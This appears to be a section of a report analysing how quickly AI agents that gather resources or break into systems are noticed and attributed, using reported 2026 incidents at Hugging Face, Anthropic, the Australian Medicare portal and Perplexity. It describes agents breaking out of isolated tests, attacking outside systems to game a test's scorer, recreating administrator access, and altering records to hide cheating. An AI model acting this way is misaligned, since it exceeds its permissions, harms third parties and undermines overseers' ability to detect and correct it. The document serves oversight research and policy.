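Falling requirements also leave less time to notice an accumulation and respond. An accumulation that starts at 10,000 H100-equivalents and doubles every three months reaches a fixed limit of one million after about 20 months. If the limit falls threefold a year, the accumulation reaches it after about 14 months, and if it falls sixfold a year, after about 12 months.

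## From an alert to the conclusion that an AI system is responsible

Twelve months may not be a comfortable margin, because most alerts show only that something is unusual, not who caused it. Suppose a cloud provider's software flags an account whose use of chips has tripled. The customer may have won a large contract, a criminal may have taken over the account, a faulty program may keep restarting the same job, or an AI agent may be doing exactly what the customer asked. The usage graph looks the same in all four cases, so investigators have to rule out each one before they can conclude that an AI system is gathering resources nobody granted it.

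### What an alert leaves open

Investigators need to know whether a person or a program took the actions, which program it was, who runs it, and whether anyone told it to behave that way. In the best-documented case so far, the July 2026 break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, those answers came weeks apart.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the attacker took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend and that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Those records showed what had happened on Hugging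 Face's machines, but not whose model was responsible.

Hugging Face had trouble reading the records. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the safeguards on commercial AI models couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out, so Hugging Face ended up using a freely available Chinese model on its own hardware.

On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. Its agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced because an attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies made the connection by comparing records.

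It took until late August to explain why the agents had done it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Because they had so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of such an incident to take weeks or months, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

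People sometimes disagree about who was responsible even when the records are complete. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question. The agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval, and another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers had access to data they were not supposed to see. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* quotes a Meta spokesperson stressing that the agent had only answered a question and that the employee knew he was dealing with a bot. If an AI system gained authority by giving advice, the records would similarly show a human making every decision.

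Outsiders have even less evidence. In September 2026 Spain's data protection authority announced the first breach reported to it that was blamed on an AI agent acting alone. Its deputy director cautioned that the information came from the affected company's notification and needed further analysis, according to Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026). Criminals now direct AI agents too, so evidence that an agent was involved does little to establish whether a person was directing it.

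### Agent identifiers and activity logs

Several researchers have proposed giving AI agents something like a registration number. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes one for each running instance of a model, such as a single chat session, and compares it to the identifier of an individual Boeing 747. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the number to look up information about it. Chan considers identifiers most worthwhile where a system could have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

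*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), to which Chan also contributed, describes how the company that runs an agent could attach an identifier to some of what the agent produces, such as purchases. A basic identifier would disclose only that an AI agent was involved, while a unique one could link the purchase to a particular agent, its user, its developer and the company running it. The paper also proposes activity logs, which record what an agent received and did. With a unique identifier, an investigator would know which company to ask, and could use that company's log to check whether the user requested the purchase.

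An agent may divide a harmful task among several sub-agents so that each part looks innocent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that identifiers could link the sub-agents to the agent that created them, and that people could then act against particular agents instead of shutting everything down. For this to work across companies, an identifier must be meaningful outside the company that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, valid within one organization's systems, from global ones that anyone on the internet could refer to, and recommends a way of translating between them.

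An AI system trying to avoid attention could leave off its identifier or use a stolen one. A missing identifier would itself be suspicious if nearly all legitimate agents had one, as a missing license plate is on a car, but adoption has barely begun. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that identifiers could become part of existing legal duties to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. One registry for AI systems that write scientific papers, *AICID* (2026), was still an early prototype in June 2026. Its records would name the base model and the human operator, which Hugging Face did not know.

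AI developers have much better logs. OpenAI and Anthropic had detailed records of what their agents did in 2026, often including the agents' reasoning, and these records made attribution possible. But nobody looked at the relevant records for weeks or months.

### The break-ins of 2026

No one has yet documented an AI system accumulating resources on a large scale, so the best direct evidence on how long it takes people to notice comes from cases where AI agents entered other people's computer systems without permission or got around restrictions on their own.

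| Case | Date of the act | First to notice | What raised the alert | When attributed | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at three organizations | from April | Anthropic | a review of old test records | July 24 | victims July 27, public July 30 |
| Google's Gemini at three companies | May | unclear | unclear | unclear | September |
| OpenAI's agent at the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI | a review of old training and test records | mid-August | government September 10, public September 24 |
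| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | the intrusion; at OpenAI, a security alert on July 19 | July 20 | public July 16 (culprit unknown) and July 21 |
| An agent in an OpenAI training run | September 20 | OpenAI | unclear | by September 25 | by September 25 |
| An unnamed operator's agent at Perplexity | from late October | Perplexity | a burst of activity from new accounts on November 2 | an AI agent, by December 3; operator not named | December 3 |

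The Hugging Face case began with a test called ExploitGym, in which OpenAI measures how well its models can attack software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, without the internet, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass anyway.

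OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission around May 26. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the service, so they rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on July 7. Agents were back on the internet within about a day. The leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realize that the agents had been communicating with each other.

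How long OpenAI took to notice depends on when the count starts. OpenAI attributed the attack nine days after the agents got into Hugging Face, 55 days after they first reached the internet through the internal service, and 91 days after one of them first left a file on that service. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The alert two days later was about new activity on OpenAI's machines that had played no part in the attack. If the agents had done nothing more after July 13, OpenAI might have needed longer to make the connection.

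Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, prompted by what OpenAI had published, and by the next day had found six runs in which models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The earliest run was from April. Someone had misconfigured the tests, so models that had been told they had no internet connection did have one. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

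Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A detector that flagged one harmless run in a thousand would have produced about 141 false alerts along with the six real ones. A company that already suspects something can manage that many alerts, and Anthropic needed only a day.

In one of these incidents, the model published a malicious program on a public software registry. The registry's security system automatically removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it. But Anthropic didn't discover that its own model had published the program until the July review.

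News of the Medicare case took longer to reach the people affected. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on Australian spending on medicines gained access to files behind a public statistics portal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names but no individual patient data. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal had refused the agent's requests several times. Those refusals would have been evidence of the agent's attempts if anyone had recorded them. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach.

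Much less is known about Google's case. The same Ukrainian article by bzh.life says that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May, and calls this the first known case of its kind. Anthropic's first incident happened a month earlier, though neither company's case was public at the time.

The shortest delay may be the one in September. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot on September 20, despite restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and had reported the incident by September 25. By then it had greatly expanded its monitoring, which may explain the speed, but one case can't establish that.

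The agent that attacked the AI company Perplexity in the autumn comes closest to resource accumulation. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that ran almost entirely on its own and searched for cloud credentials that would have let it use two of the newest AI models at someone else's expense. It failed at Perplexity, but related attacks reportedly obtained credentials at two other companies. The first accounts used in the attack dated from October 24 to 28, and Perplexity's own AI agent platform flagged the activity on November 2, five to nine days later. The activity was spread over so many accounts that no single one showed its full extent. Someone had evidently given the agent its objective, so this was theft using an AI tool rather than an AI system acting against its operator's wishes.

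Victims rarely noticed first. On October 15, India's Computer Emergency Response Team issued an advisory about AI agents that, during research and testing, had exceeded their tasks and read Indian organizations' business records. None of the organizations had detected the access, and they learned of it only after the AI developers reviewed their own records, according to Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*. Hugging Face and Perplexity, the two victims in the table that did notice, are both AI companies and faced attacks involving thousands of automated actions.

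### How long noticing and telling took

A developer can notice an incident quickly but be slow to tell people about it, or the reverse. The next table shows the delay in noticing and the delay in telling people separately for the three cases with usable dates. The count starts on July 11 for the Hugging Face attack and on August 15 for the Medicare discovery.

| Case | From the act to attribution | From attribution to telling the victim | From attribution to public disclosure |
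|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | same day | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | about 58 days | about 26 days | about 40 days |
| Anthropic's earliest break-in | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 6 days |

ITPro reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian and others.

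The message then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had sent it to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They read it on September 11 and informed Australia's signals intelligence agency on September 15, but the department didn't ask OpenAI for details until September 22, 12 days after the email arrived. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that ministers weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing that day.

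Late disclosure does less damage if the developer can stop the agent without outside help, as OpenAI could. It would matter more if the AI system had rented chips or bank accounts elsewhere, because the cloud provider and the bank wouldn't know to close those accounts until they heard about the problem. That delay would add to the time needed to respond.

These delays are short if an accumulation doubles every three months, because it would then take 20 months to grow from 10,000 to a million H100-equivalents. It would grow by about half in 58 days and roughly double in the time Anthropic took. If it doubled every half month, people would have only about 3.3 months to both notice and respond, and a delay like Anthropic's would use up most or all of that.

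### Why the delays may mislead

The list contains only cases that somebody discovered. If an AI agent broke into a company in May 2026 and nobody has found out, the delay in detecting it is still growing and isn't included in any average. A review in July also couldn't find a two-year delay, because the agents had existed for only a few months.

Anthropic's review and the one in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach both followed the Hugging Face attack. If that attack had happened two months later, both companies might have taken two months longer to discover the other break-ins. Their delays therefore reflect when they decided to look more than how well their alarms worked. It is encouraging that old records can expose activity that no alarm caught, but a company needs a reason to search them. In 2026 the reason was a conspicuous attack on an outside company.

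Most of these agents weren't gathering resources. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a test score or an answer, and Anthropic's were trying to complete an exercise they had been told was a simulation. Some of their actions along the way look like small-scale accumulation. One of Anthropic's models tried several ways to get money for a phone number, and failed. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator control using access material that earlier agents had left behind. ROME's cryptocurrency mining at Alibaba remains the clearest case of an AI system diverting chips.

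Resource accumulation might be easier to notice than a break-in, because it goes on for months and keeps producing new bills or payments. It might also be harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to complain if the bills are paid.

Few of the agents tried hard to hide from people. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase evidence of cheating, but they discussed these attempts openly in their reasoning and aimed nearly all of them at automatic graders. METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, but OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two statements may refer to different records. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of the investigation.

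METR's account has its own limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from it, although METR says the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions except where the report mentions them. The investigators also admit they weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators. Their investigation mainly covered July 7 to 13, so the dates of the earlier warnings come only from OpenAI.

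In almost all of these cases, the developer owned the machines, kept the logs and could read much of the agents' reasoning. Investigators would have little of this if an AI system ran on rented chips behind a front company. They would be in Hugging Face's position on July 16, with a detailed record of the activity but without knowing whose system it was.

### Whether people believe the warning

*Can we just pull the plug?*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that noticing would not be enough. It says that when companies saw AI systems planning to steal their own weights, they "found reasons to dismiss each incident". A company might decide that the system was too incompetent to succeed, or that it had behaved this way only because the test was artificial. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that a company might not notice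 an escape until the system was already running elsewhere.

OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face attack fits this description fairly well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. On June 27 its staff had traced an alert to the right test but let the test continue. In early July they treated the agents' activity as a security fault, fixed the fault and started again.

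Some later explanations also resemble the ones that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. OpenAI called the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of events. Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' adherence to what people want from them. Such explanations can be true. Anthropic's models had been told that they were in a simulation, and its newest model stopped when it realized that its target was real. But an older model, Opus 4.7, recognized in all four of its runs that the system was real and carried on, which an operational failure doesn't fully explain.

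After July the companies did much of what, according to the web supplement, they had failed to do earlier. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on July 20, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, although it found one more version from the same family still running on July 29. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident database, records a temporary halt in training as well. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it paused more work after the September incident.

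These pauses delayed the companies in a highly competitive industry, so it is hard to argue that they simply explained the warnings away. Most of the pauses were short, however. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI could argue that it had improved its safeguards during the pause.

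OpenAI also now expects the staff on call to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have called in the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company designed the monitoring with this attack in mind, and the next one may look different. The rule will also be hard to keep if false alerts become frequent, because every pause costs money.

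The companies reacted most strongly once outsiders had been harmed and the public knew. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. An AI system that quietly earned money and paid its bills would cause no visible harm, and the people who noticed it might respond as OpenAI's staff did in June. The closest counterexample is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the model's planned October release because the company's own tests showed that it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. But the decision followed a summer of public incidents, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI would have taken the same test result as seriously in the spring.
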